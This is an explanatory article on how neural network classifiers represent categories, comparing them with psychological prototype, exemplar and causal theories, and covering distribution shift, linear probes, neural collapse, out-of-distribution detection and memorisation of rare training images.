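# How neural networks represent categories and generalise under distribution shift

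## Categories, representations and kinds of distribution shift

A neural network classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into categories. It learns from labelled examples rather than following sorting rules written by engineers. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until most of its answers match the labels. The trained network usually does well on new inputs from the same source as its training data. When the inputs come from another source, or from the same source a few years later, researchers call the change in the data a distribution shift. Accuracy then sometimes stays high and sometimes falls sharply. One line of research tries to explain the difference by how the network represents a category such as "dog" or "true statement". Most of the candidate answers come from psychologists, who since the 1960s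 have studied how people represent categories.

### From an input to a category

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function. For a photograph, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel, and each later layer receives the previous layer's output. The list of numbers that a layer computes for an input is the input's representation at that layer. This list is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per unit. *Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2003) proposed that human knowledge of meaning also takes the form of patterns of activation across many simple units, and that these patterns depend on connection weights that experience gradually adjusts.

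The last step is simpler than the ones before it. Let h be the vector at the penultimate layer. For each category k the network holds a weight vector w(k) and a constant b(k), and computes a score:

score(k) = w(k) · h + b(k)

The network picks the category with the highest score. The softmax, a standard formula, turns the scores into probabilities by taking e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior* (Singh, Peterson and colleagues, 2020) trained two image networks on ten categories. h had 192 numbers in one network and 256 in the other, and the last step reduced them to ten scores.

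The scores are linear in h, so the points where two categories have equal scores form a flat surface. A network of this kind therefore learns flat boundaries between categories. Singh and colleagues point out that it does not explicitly represent the categories themselves, either as an average dog or as a list of dogs. The vectors may still cluster as if around an average dog, and late in training they often do, a pattern called neural collapse. The architecture alone does not determine whether this happens, so it has to be measured.

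### Prototypes and exemplars

For a long time philosophers took a category to be a group of things that share a defining feature. *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (Zubek and Kuncheva, 2018) describes Wittgenstein's counterexample, the category of games. Card games, ball games and ring-a-ring-a-roses resemble one another in many overlapping ways, but no one feature is common to all games. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues gave this idea experimental support. They found that natural categories have this family-resemblance structure and that people judge some members to be better examples than others. An item's typicality is how good an example of its category people judge it to be.

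The prototype account explains typicality by proposing that people abstract an average from the category members they meet and judge new items by their closeness to it. The classic source is Michael Posner and Steven Keele's 1968 experiments with dot patterns. Earlier work had established that people can learn to classify distortions of a pattern without having seen the original, according to the abstract that Psychology Software Tools prints with its version of the task.

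Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that no average is necessary. In their theory, a new item cues memories of similar items, called exemplars, and people judge its category from those exemplars alone. This theory, too, predicts that people classify typical items quickly and confidently, because such items resemble many stored members. Robert Nosofsky generalised the theory in 1986.

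Both accounts have a standard mathematical form, which Hutchinson, Little and Osth (2026), in *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, set out side by side. Each starts from a weighted distance between two items x and y that differ along several dimensions:

d(x, y) = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + … + wₙ|xₙ − yₙ|

The weights here stand for attention and sum to 1. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance, at a rate that depends on a sensitivity parameter c:

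s(x, y) = e^(−c · d(x, y))

The prototype rule compares x with one point per category, P(A) and P(B):

probability of A = s(x, P(A)) / [s(x, P(A)) + s(x, P(B))]

The exemplar rule adds up the similarities to every stored member a of category A and every stored member b of category B:

probability of A = Σ s(x, a) / [Σ s(x, a) + Σ s(x, b)]

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the similarities on the separate dimensions multiply. As *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* notes, two items therefore count as highly similar only if they are similar on all dimensions. The exponential also makes the nearest exemplars dominate the sum, so a single close match can outweigh several members at a moderate distance.

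A one-dimensional example shows how much the two rules can differ. Category A has members at 0, 0 and 6, category B has three members at 4, and c is 1. The averages are 2 for A and 4 for B.

| New item | Rule | Total similarity to A | Total similarity to B | Choice | Probability of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Prototype | 0.018 (distance 4) | 0.135 (distance 2) | B | 0.88 |
| 6 | Exemplar | 1.00 | 0.41 | A | 0.71 |
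| 20 | Prototype | 0.000000015 (distance 18) | 0.00000011 (distance 16) | B | 0.88 |
| 20 | Exemplar | 0.00000084 | 0.00000034 | A | 0.71 |

The prototype rule has a single boundary at 3 and assigns everything above it to B, including the item at 6, which A already contains. The exemplar rule assigns only the range from about 1.8 to 5.5 to B, and the rest to A. The item at 20 is far outside the data, yet the two rules assign it to different categories with the same probabilities as the item at 6. This difference depends on one remembered member of A, the 6. If it were deleted or mislabelled, the exemplar rule would assign both items to B.

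If the sensitivity parameter c is below about 0.5, similarity falls off so slowly that the three members of B outweigh the exact match at 6, and the exemplar rule also chooses B. An exemplar model with low sensitivity can thus behave like a prototype model.

This makes it hard to establish whether people use prototypes or exemplars. *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* describes an experiment in which 29 participants learned two species of cartoon animal that differed on eight features. During learning, they classified animals they had studied more accurately than new animals equally far from the prototype (83% against 77%), which the exemplar account predicts and the prototype account does not. By the final test, that advantage was no longer statistically reliable, and the prototype model gave the better fit for 66% of participants. But the fits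 of the two models are correlated, because an item close to the stored members of a category is usually close to their average as well. The prototype model would therefore fit fairly well even for a participant who relied purely on exemplars.

Exceptions, like the 6 in the example, are what distinguish the models. Hutchinson and colleagues analyse a task with 14 nonsense words in two categories. One category might have the prototype "gafuzi" and the other "livamo", and the first would also contain "livazo", which is one letter away from the second category's prototype. No prototype model can classify both "livazo" and its ordinary neighbours correctly. Devraj, Griffiths and Zhang, who devised the task in its present form, had found that the exemplar model's advantage shrank as words came back at longer intervals. They inferred that people fall back on prototypes as memories of particular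 words become less useful. Hutchinson and colleagues reply that forgetting exemplars at a constant rate produces the same pattern, because the exemplar model loses its advantage when accuracy on exceptions drops, however people represent the categories. They concede that a mixture of prototypes and exemplars fits the data equally well, but prefer forgetting as the simpler explanation. Whether people use prototypes or exemplars was still an open question in psychology in January 2026, after nearly fifty years.

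The difference between prototype and exemplar theories may also be a matter of degree. According to Zubek and Kuncheva, the only technical difference is how many points represent a category. Singh and colleagues built networks with one point per category, one per training image, and various numbers in between.

In a neural network, the distance between items also depends on the layer. An example is a network of three units that takes a position x on the same line as input. The first unit computes x − 4 when that is positive and 0 otherwise, the second computes 4 − x when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the third adds the two, which gives the distance from 4. In the third unit's output, category A's members are at 4, 4 and 2, with an average of 3.33, and all of B is at 0. A single threshold now separates the categories, which no threshold on the original line could do. The item at 6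 becomes 2, which is closer to 3.33 than to 0, so the prototype rule now assigns it to A. The item at 20 becomes 16 and also goes to A. Anyone who claims that a network stores prototypes or exemplars therefore has to say at which layer this holds.

At the penultimate layer the prototype rule has a close relation to the linear last step. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, applied both psychological rules to vectors from image networks, and measured closeness by squared distance. In the simplest case, where every dimension counts equally, the squared distance from h to a prototype P(k) is

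|h|² − 2 P(k) · h + |P(k)|²

The first term is the same for every category, so it drops out of the comparison. The remaining terms are linear in h, so choosing the nearest prototype is equivalent to using a linear last step with weights 2P(k) and constant −|P(k)|². But a linear last step is not by itself evidence of prototypes, because training can produce weights that have little to do with the category averages.

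### Causes instead of distances

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that similarity leaves out what people know about why features go together. Rehder's *Causal Categorization with Bayes Nets* gives the example that people think birds nest in trees because they can fly. An animal that nests in trees but cannot fly therefore seems a less plausible bird than one that cannot fly and nests on the ground, like an ostrich, even though the second has fewer of the usual features of birds.

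Rehder's theory makes membership a matter of likelihood: an item belongs to a category to the extent that the category's causal mechanisms would have produced it. Suppose a category has four features, and the first causes the other three. The cause is present with probability c (a different quantity from the sensitivity above). When present, it brings about each effect with probability m, and each effect can also arise from some unknown background cause with probability b. An item with all four features then has the likelihood

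c · [1 − (1 − m)(1 − b)]³

and an item with the three effects but without their cause has the likelihood

(1 − c) · b³

Rehder tested this on 108 undergraduates, who learned about invented categories such as Lake Victoria Shrimp. One group learned that one feature caused the other three (a large amount of a neurotransmitter, for instance, prolongs the shrimp's flight response), a second learned that three features each caused the fourth, and a control group learned only the features. All then rated each of the 16 possible combinations of features for category membership, from 0 to 100. The first group gave an item with the three effects but no cause 39.4, and an item with none of the four features 60.0. The second group gave an item with the three causes but no effect 33.8, and an item with no features 70.0. Both groups therefore rated an item with three of the category's features below an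 item with none, an order that no rule that counts shared features can produce.

The experiment is limited as evidence about ordinary categories. Participants read about the mechanisms but never saw an example, so they had no remembered members to use for comparison. The control group's ratings also varied little, from 65.6 to 75.6, which suggests that resemblance to a typical shrimp had little effect on anyone's judgments. Later experiments by Rehder and Kim (2009) extended the idea to hidden causes. They found that a visible feature counts for more when the underlying features that define the category cause it, because people can then infer those features from what they see.

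Under the causal account, distance cannot determine which category the two items on the line belong to. Suppose the numbers count the spots on beetles. Species A might get spots only from an infection, which can leave any number of them, while a gene gives species B exactly four. The beetles with 6 and 20 spots would then both be infected members of A. Alternatively, species A might never have spots, while species B starts with four and gains more with age. Both beetles would then belong to B, and a collector would have put the six-spotted one in the wrong drawer. The six training points are the same in both cases. If neither species could produce 20 spots, the beetle with 20 spots belongs to neither.

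Rogers and McClelland objected that supporters of the wider family of views that Murphy and Medin started had not described, in terms of processing, what a causal theory is or how memory holds one. Rehder's equations partly address this by defining what a person computes, but they do not explain how a network of simple units would store or learn it. It is not obvious where a classifier that has seen only labelled examples would get knowledge of mechanisms.

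### Kinds of distribution shift

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. The second term covers several very different situations.

Corruption changes the inputs but not their categories. Fog, blur or a noisy sensor degrades a photograph of a dog, but the photograph still shows a dog, and "dog" is still one of the network's output categories.

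A distribution can also shift because the proportions of its subgroups change, while the individual inputs stay the same. Suppose a network that classifies skin lesions is right for 95% of patients with light skin and 70% of patients with dark skin, and 90% of the patients in its test data have light skin. Its average accuracy is 92.5%. In a clinic where the proportions are reversed, its average accuracy falls to 72.5%, although its accuracy within each group is unchanged. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the network does worst, is 70% in both places, so measuring it on the test data would have revealed the problem in advance.

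In a broken correlation, a feature that went with the category in training stops doing so. For example, a hospital might use a portable X-ray machine mainly for its sickest patients, and a network trained there might learn to diagnose pneumonia partly from the mark the machine leaves on the image. At a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, the mark no longer helps identify pneumonia. The mark is a spurious feature, while the shadow of fluid in the lung is a causal feature, because the physics linking the disease to the shadow is the same at every hospital. Bird classifiers that rely on water or land in the background are a much-studied example of the same problem. A broken correlation is often a change in the proportions of subgroups, such as patients with pneumonia whose images lack the mark. The two kinds of shift differ in degree, but the difference matters in practice. If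 that subgroup was rare in training, the network had some chance to learn from it, but if it was absent, the training data gave no reason to prefer the shadow to the mark.

The most drastic case is the appearance of new categories, which researchers call a class-level shift. If a network trained to classify ten kinds of animal and vehicle is shown a giraffe, which is not one of the ten, every label it can give is wrong.

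### Generalising and detecting

Generalisation means labelling a foggy photograph of a dog "dog". With a giraffe, the best the system can do is signal that the input is unfamiliar, which is called detection. A network can have either ability without the other. It may classify foggy photographs well but give giraffes a confident wrong label. It may also have a detector that flags every foggy photograph, even though the network classifies them correctly. The X-ray case is difficult for both abilities, because an image with a familiar mark and a familiar healthy lung need not look unusual.

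The numbers on the line show why a classifier's confidence can be a poor detector. The exemplar rule gives A a probability of 0.71 both at 6 and at 20, but the total similarity to all six members is 1.41 at 6 and about 0.0000012 at 20, more than a million times smaller. The rule divides by this total to get probabilities, which removes the information a detector needs. A linear last step can be worse. If the vector h becomes ten times longer without changing direction, the gaps between the scores also grow tenfold (ignoring the constants), and a probability of 0.88 between two categories rises above 0.99999999. Whether strange inputs produce long vectors depends on the earlier layers.

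The usual measure of detection is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, the score might measure familiarity, with familiar images as the positives. If two familiar images score 0.9 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the familiar image scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that unfamiliar images tend to score higher than familiar ones. The AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off between "familiar" and "unfamiliar", so it doesn't show how many false alarms a particular cut-off would cause.

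### What a linear probe shows

To find out whether a network's representations contain a category, researchers often use a linear probe. They freeze the network, record the vectors that one layer computes for a set of labelled inputs, train a separate linear classifier to predict the labels from those vectors, and test it on vectors it has not seen. High accuracy means that a flat boundary at that layer separates the categories, at least for inputs like those in the test. The categories need not be among the network's own training labels, so researchers can look for something like truth in a model trained only to predict text.

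A probe can detect information that the network does not use. For example, a penultimate layer might have two units, one that separates dogs from cats and one that records whether the photograph was taken indoors. If the last layer gives the second unit zero weight, a probe for "indoors" can reach 100% accuracy even though that unit has no effect on the output. To show that the network uses the information, an experimenter has to change the activations along the direction the probe found and check whether the output changes.

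A probe's accuracy also doesn't establish which property it has found. If every indoor photograph in the probe's data is dark, a probe for "indoors" may be detecting brightness, and only photographs of bright rooms or dark streets will show the difference. A probe can fail when a correlation breaks, just as the network can. A linear probe can also fail when the information is present. On the original line, no linear probe could separate category A from category B, although each item's position completely determined its category. Two layers later, a single threshold was enough to separate them.

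## Image classes that converge on their averages

Late in training, the vectors that an image classifier computes for training images of the same category often converge until they nearly equal their average. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described this pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* and named it neural collapse. They trained networks of three common designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard image datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories). They trained for 300 epochs, or passes through the training images, on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets.

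These runs continue well past the point where the network classifies every training image correctly, into what Papyan and colleagues call the terminal phase of training. The training error stays at about zero, but the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is still positive and keeps falling. Accuracy on new images fell during this phase in only three of the 21 combinations of network design and dataset, though so much extra training might be expected to harm it.

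### The four properties

Suppose the training images fall into C categories. Let μ(k) be the average of the penultimate-layer vectors h over the images in category k, and let μ be the average over all training images. The centred average m(k) = μ(k) − μ points from the overall average to the category's average.

The first property is that the variation within each category shrinks to zero. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured it by a simple ratio:

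average of |h − μ(k)|² / average of |m(k)|² → 0

The second is that the centred averages become equally long and spread evenly apart, so that for any two different categories j and k

|m(j)| − |m(k)| → 0 and cosine of the angle between m(j) and m(k) → −1/(C − 1)

The third is that the weight vector w(k) of each category in the last layer turns until it points in the same direction as the centred average:

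w(k)/|w(k)| − m(k)/|m(k)| → 0

The fourth is that the network's decision comes to agree with the choice of the nearest category average:

category with the highest w(k) · h + b(k) → category with the smallest |h − μ(k)|

The cosine follows from the even spread. If every category has equally many images, the centred averages add up to zero. Suppose they all have length r and every pair has the same cosine q. With C categories, the dot product of m(1) with their sum is r² + (C − 1)r²q. This must be zero, so q = −1/(C − 1). For three categories, q is −0.5, an angle of 120 degrees, and the averages form an equilateral triangle. For four, it is about −0.33 and they form a tetrahedron. For ten, it is about −0.11, or 96 degrees, and for ImageNet's 1,000 categories it is about −0.001, which is almost a right angle.

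This arrangement, called a simplex equiangular tight frame, spreads the vectors as widely as possible. The squared length of a sum of C unit vectors is C plus the cosines of all ordered pairs of distinct vectors. Since a squared length cannot be negative, the average cosine cannot be below −1/(C − 1). The arrangement needs at least C − 1 dimensions, and some networks have fewer. Kim and Yoon (2026) point out in *MahaVar* that ViT-B, a widely used image network, cannot fit the full arrangement for ImageNet's 1,000 categories because its penultimate layer has only 768 dimensions.

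### Why training favours this arrangement

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. If there are ten categories and the correct category's score exceeds each of the others by a gap g, the loss is ln(1 + 9e^(−g)), which is 0.059 for a gap of 5 and 0.0004 for a gap of 10. The network classifies the image correctly in both cases, but training can still reduce the loss by widening the gap.

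The easiest way to widen all the gaps is to make the vectors and weights longer. Most training procedures limit this with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. With length limited, widening the gaps further depends on the directions of the vectors. For the same total gap, the loss is lower when all competitors are equally far behind. Two competitors at gaps of 2 and 8 contribute e^(−2) + e^(−8), or about 0.136, while two at gaps of 5 contribute about 0.013.

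Theorists make this precise with the unconstrained features model, which ignores the earlier layers and treats the vector h of each training image as freely adjustable. If the last-layer weights are fixed, the loss for one image plus a penalty on the length of h is a bowl-shaped function of h with a single lowest point. This function depends on the image only through its label, so all dog images have the same lowest point, which gives the first property. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) cites a proof that, in this model, the full collapsed arrangement is the only global minimum of cross-entropy with such penalties. Papyan and colleagues gave a different justification. If small random noise displaces each vector from its category's average, and the averages have limited length,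 the simplex makes errors rarest as the noise becomes small.

Both arguments concern the best possible arrangement, not whether training reaches it. In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in some 3,900 training runs that this depends on the optimiser, the rule that converts the gradient of the loss into changes of the weights. Two of the optimisers they compared, Adam and AdamW, both rescale the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. Adam adds weight decay to the gradient before the rescaling, while AdamW applies it to the weights separately.

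In one comparison on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, networks trained with Adam and AdamW both reached almost zero training error. The misalignment between weights and averages was 0.29 with Adam and 0.78 with AdamW, and the variation within categories was 0.04 with Adam and 0.20 with AdamW. Zhao and colleagues also used a stricter test, based on the sum of the weight vectors. The centred averages add up to zero, so weight vectors that align with them must too. Under AdamW, this sum grew during training instead of shrinking. They proved that the sum settles at a value above zero under a simplified relative of AdamW that uses only the sign of each gradient.

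The clusters still tightened under AdamW, with variation within categories falling by 97% from its initial value, but the rest of the geometry did not appear. AdamW is a standard optimiser for language models and other transformers, so it would be unsafe to assume the full pattern in those models without measuring it.

### Whether collapse is prototype learning

Under full collapse, the network's decisions follow the prototype rule exactly, with the category averages as prototypes. It is less clear whether the network has learned prototypes in the psychologists' sense.

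Prototype theory explains typicality by how far an item is from its category's average. After full collapse, all training images in a category have the same vector, so distance from the average cannot explain why a textbook photograph of a Labrador is a better example of a dog than a blurred one of a dachshund from behind. Exceptions also become indistinguishable from other members. In the earlier example with numbers on a line, the prototype rule assigned category A's member at 6 to category B. A network with zero training error has to label that item A, and collapse then places it on A's average with the others. A mislabelled image ends up on the average of the wrong category. The final arrangement looks the same whether the network found a common pattern in its training images or memorised some of them individually.

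The class averages are a result of training. Researchers calculate them afterwards, and the network does not use them as templates. Training adjusts the earlier layers and the last layer together until the vectors and the weights line up. In psychological experiments on prototypes, by contrast, the items have fixed features and the learner has to find their centre.

The evidence for collapse is weaker for new members of a category, where a prototype would be most useful. Hui and colleagues distinguished collapse on the training images from two kinds of collapse on test images. Strong collapse means that the network maps every test image to the average of its correct category, while weak collapse requires only that it map each one to some category's average, perhaps the wrong one. Strong collapse cannot hold in general, because it would have to hold for training sets of any size, and a network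 trained on ten images would then yield a perfect classifier.

Hui and colleagues trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets for 80,000 steps each. The variation among training images fell close to zero in most cases, with exceptions such as VGG networks on CIFAR-10. The variation among test images levelled off well above zero in every case. When the number of CIFAR-10 training images increased from 12,500 to 50,000, test images clustered more tightly but training images clustered less tightly, at least by the time training stopped. Hui and colleagues conclude that neural collapse is mainly an optimisation phenomenon. They add that a network can collapse perfectly on its training data and give random answers on everything else, and that networks trained for less than one epoch can generalise well without any collapse.

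*Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), an AIhub interview about a follow-up paper by Han, Papyan and Donoho, says that collapse does occur on test data, "but at a much slower rate". The disagreement is partly about terminology, because test images do move closer to their averages, but Hui and colleagues reserve "collapse" for variation that goes to zero with a training set of fixed size. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* makes a more general objection, rejecting the idea of a single prototype point per category based on measurements in deep networks and in the inferotemporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. It is therefore more accurate to describe a category of new images as a cloud around an average than as a point.

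### Transfer to categories absent from training

The variation that remains inside that cloud matters when someone reuses a trained network for new categories. In *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) make the theoretical case that collapse helps. They bound the error on a new task by the variation within the new categories relative to the distance between their averages. If this ratio is small, a few labelled examples are enough to locate each average and classify the rest. According to the review *Neural Collapse* (2022), collapse on the training data leads to small errors on new categories if there are enough training categories and enough images in each. The argument assumes that the new categories are drawn from the same population as the old ones.

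Hui and colleagues show that training on few categories can cause a network to lose distinctions that a later task needs. Suppose a network learns to sort the ten CIFAR-10 categories into animals and objects, and new images collapse completely onto two points. A classifier using its vectors can then identify the ten original categories with at most 20% accuracy, because it must give all images at the same point the same label. To test partial collapse, they trained a network to distinguish animals from vehicles, using four kinds of each, and saved copies during training. They then trained each copy further to tell all eight kinds apart. Copies that had collapsed more reached lower accuracy, as they did in a similar test that began with odd and even handwritten digits. The more collapsed copies had also trained for longer, so the experiment does not separate the effect of collapse from other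 effects of long training.

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared layers instead of moments in training. They took a VGG network trained on 100 ImageNet categories and measured collapse at several layers. At each layer, they also trained a probe to classify images from four other datasets, which shared no categories with the training data, and tested how well the layer's vectors distinguished those images from images in the training categories. More collapsed layers were worse for classifying the new categories (a correlation of −0.60) and better for detecting them (0.77).

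Depth is a possible confounder here, since later layers are usually both more collapsed and more specialised in the training task. Harun and colleagues therefore also manipulated collapse directly. They added a loss term that pushes neighbouring vectors apart in the main part of the network, and attached a further block, the projector, whose fixed simplex geometry encourages collapse. In one comparison, a probe on the less collapsed main part misclassified 57% of images from new categories, against 84% for the projector. But the projector was better at detecting unfamiliar images, though both did poorly. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the projector also accepted 69% of unfamiliar ones, and the main part 91%.

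Harun and colleagues use "generalisation" to mean success with new categories. They give their probe labelled examples of those categories, so their result is about reusing a representation. It does not show whether collapse helps or harms a network labelling a photograph of a dog in fog.

The number of training categories probably explains much of the difference from Galanti and colleagues' results. After full collapse, the vectors for C categories can differ in at most C − 1 directions. With two categories, there is only one direction, which is not enough to keep eight kinds of animal and vehicle apart. With a thousand, there are up to 999, so a network may be able to distinguish a new kind of bird by how much it resembles each known kind. Collapse discards information that the training labels did not require, and whether this harms transfer depends on whether the new task needs that information.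 Other researchers have tried to predict transfer using the shape and dimension of each category's cloud of vectors before it collapses.

### Detecting unfamiliar images by their distance from the averages

If familiar images gather around a few points, an image far from all of them is probably unfamiliar. The best-known detector of this kind uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions in which members of a category usually vary. With Σ for the covariance of the vectors around their category averages, the squared distance to category k is

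d(k) = (h − μ(k))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ(k))

and the detector flags an image if the smallest of these distances exceeds a threshold.

Kim and Yoon proposed using the other distances as well. Suppose ten categories have collapsed fully and their averages are one unit apart. The ordinary squared distances from a dog image are 0 to the dog average and 1 to each of the other nine, so their variance is 0.09. An image in the middle of the ten averages is equally far from all of them, so its variance is zero. Their detector, MahaVar, adds this variance to the score. They compared it with earlier detectors on networks trained on three datasets and averaged the AUROC over several sets of unfamiliar images.

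| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.899 | 0.787 | 0.808 |
| Distance to nearest average | 0.881 | 0.669 | 0.802 |
| The same, with all vectors scaled to equal length | 0.908 | 0.828 | 0.878 |
| The same, plus variance (MahaVar) | 0.911 | 0.838 | 0.886 |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 0.918 | 0.784 | 0.834 |

The plain distance to the nearest average did worse than the network's confidence on all three datasets. Most of the gain came from scaling the vectors to equal length, which removes differences in length that have little to do with the category. Adding the variance raised the score by about 0.01 or less, and the variance alone reached only 0.599 on ImageNet. The method in the last row corresponds to the exemplar theory because it compares a new image with individual training images. It was the best method on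 CIFAR-10, which has the fewest categories, but did worse than the scaled distance to averages on the other two datasets.

These results come from the researchers who developed MahaVar, and they tuned the weight of its variance term on a validation set that included unfamiliar images. Even so, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images on ImageNet, MahaVar accepted 45% of unfamiliar ones. It had the most trouble with unfamiliar categories that resemble ImageNet's own. Its AUROC was 0.730 on the hardest of these sets, compared with 0.968 on a set of nature photographs. The network's representations of new images from familiar categories do not fully converge on their category averages, so representations of similar but unfamiliar images can fall among them.

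The degree of collapse also helps to predict which detector will work best. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked a wide range of detectors on networks trained on four image datasets. Networks with similar collapse measurements tended to have similar rankings, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. Detectors based on averages or category boundaries did better in more collapsed networks, while those based on gradients or the shape of the data did better in less collapsed ones. The researchers then fitted a predictor to networks of one design (VGG-13) and used it to choose detectors for another (ResNet-18). It used eight collapse measurements from the training data and needed no unfamiliar images for the new network. Its shortlists came closer to the best possible choice than the strongest single detector did, cutting the average shortfall by 55 to 80%. The predictor did not identify which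 images the network would get wrong.

### Errors on corrupted images

Corruption leaves the categories unchanged, so the question is why a network mislabels a noisy dog. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, explain such errors as misalignment between the image's vector and the weights of its correct category. They measure it by

d(k) = | h/|h| − w(k)/|w(k)| |

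This distance is zero when an image's vector and a category's weights point the same way. For a training image and its correct category, it shrinks towards zero late in training. When noise or snow was added to ImageNet photographs, the vectors of misclassified images lay far from the weights of the correct category and closer to those of a wrong one. The difference between the two distances grew as the corruption became more severe.

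Part of this finding is true by definition. If the weight vectors are equally long and the constants b(k) are zero, the category with the smallest d(k) always gets the highest score, so a misclassified image must be closer to a wrong weight vector than to the right one. The account therefore restates the error at the penultimate layer and doesn't explain why snow moves a dog image's vector towards another category. It also can't be used to predict errors, because measuring the distance to the correct category requires the correct label.

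Misclassified images were, on average, farther from the weights of the category the network chose than correctly classified images were. This distance can be measured without the true label, so it could serve as a warning that a prediction is wrong. Chen and colleagues use such distances in a method that keeps adjusting the network while it is in use, pulling each image's vector towards the weights of its most plausible categories. The method reached an average accuracy of 66.61% on the corrupted ImageNet photographs, ahead of Tent, an earlier method that adjusts a network to make its predictions more confident. Chen and colleagues' method also filters out images with very uncertain predictions, so its accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of realignment.

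## Rare examples that a network has to remember

Retraining a network without one of its training images shows whether it had memorised that image or learned the label from a pattern shared with others. This can't be determined from the image's vector after full collapse. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated the effect of leaving out each training image in MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

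### Memorisation and influence scores

The memorisation score of a training example i is the difference between two probabilities:

mem(i) = P(network labels i correctly, trained with i) − P(network labels i correctly, trained without i)

Training is partly random because the initial weights are random, so each probability is an average over many training runs. Suppose networks trained with a particular photograph of a bee label it "bee" 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 20% of the time. The photograph's score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, so the networks label it correctly mostly because they trained on it. A typical photograph of a bee scores close to 0, since a network can learn its label from the other bee photographs, but a mislabelled photograph can score close to 1.

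The influence of a training example i on a test example j has the same form:

infl(i, j) = P(network labels j correctly, trained with i) − P(network labels j correctly, trained without i)

Memorisation is thus the influence of an example on itself.

Estimating one of these scores directly to within about 0.1 takes on the order of 100 training runs with the image left out, so a dataset of 50,000 images would need about 5 million runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the images. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, so any given image was in the training data of about 2,800 of them and absent from about 1,200. Comparing the two groups gives that image's score, and the same 4,000 networks can be used to score every other image. For ImageNet they trained 2,000 networks. A drawback of this method is that the scores describe networks trained on 70% of the data,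 which have to rely on fewer similar images.

### What the networks memorised

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 images, or 36%, scored above 0.25. Images with high scores were a mixture of unusual views, ambiguous pictures and mislabelled images.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, points out that the average memorisation score equals the expected gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data, which makes a large share of memorised images less surprising. If a network labels all its training images correctly and 76% of new ones, roughly the accuracy on CIFAR-100 here, its average score must be about 0.24. The scores also show which images account for the gap and whether memorising them is useful.

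Feldman and Zhang tested whether memorised images are useful by removing them and retraining. Removing the 32% of ImageNet images with a memorisation score of 0.3 or more lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. They then looked for pairs in which a memorised training image (a score of at least 0.25) raised accuracy on a test image of the same category by at least 0.15.

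| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of these test images depended on a single training image, and the two usually looked very similar. The CIFAR-100 pairs involve at most 1,015 training images, about 2% of the total, but removing them lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the loss fell on the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy dropped from 72.14% to 45.38%. The network classifies an unusual item correctly because it was trained on one very similar item, which is close to what exemplar theory describes.

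Some of these pairs are artefacts of how people collected the datasets. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken in the same session, which are common in CIFAR-100. Memorising such images does not help a network if its future inputs come from another source. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and those pairs mostly showed different scenes.

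Most memorised images had no detectable effect on any test image, a point the overview *SoK* (2023) makes in general terms. In CIFAR-100, at most 1,015 of the 18,099 memorised images had such an effect. But the test set has only 10,000 images. If a kind of bee makes up one in 50,000 photographs, the chance that the test set contains one is about 18%, so the experiment would miss most of the useful cases.

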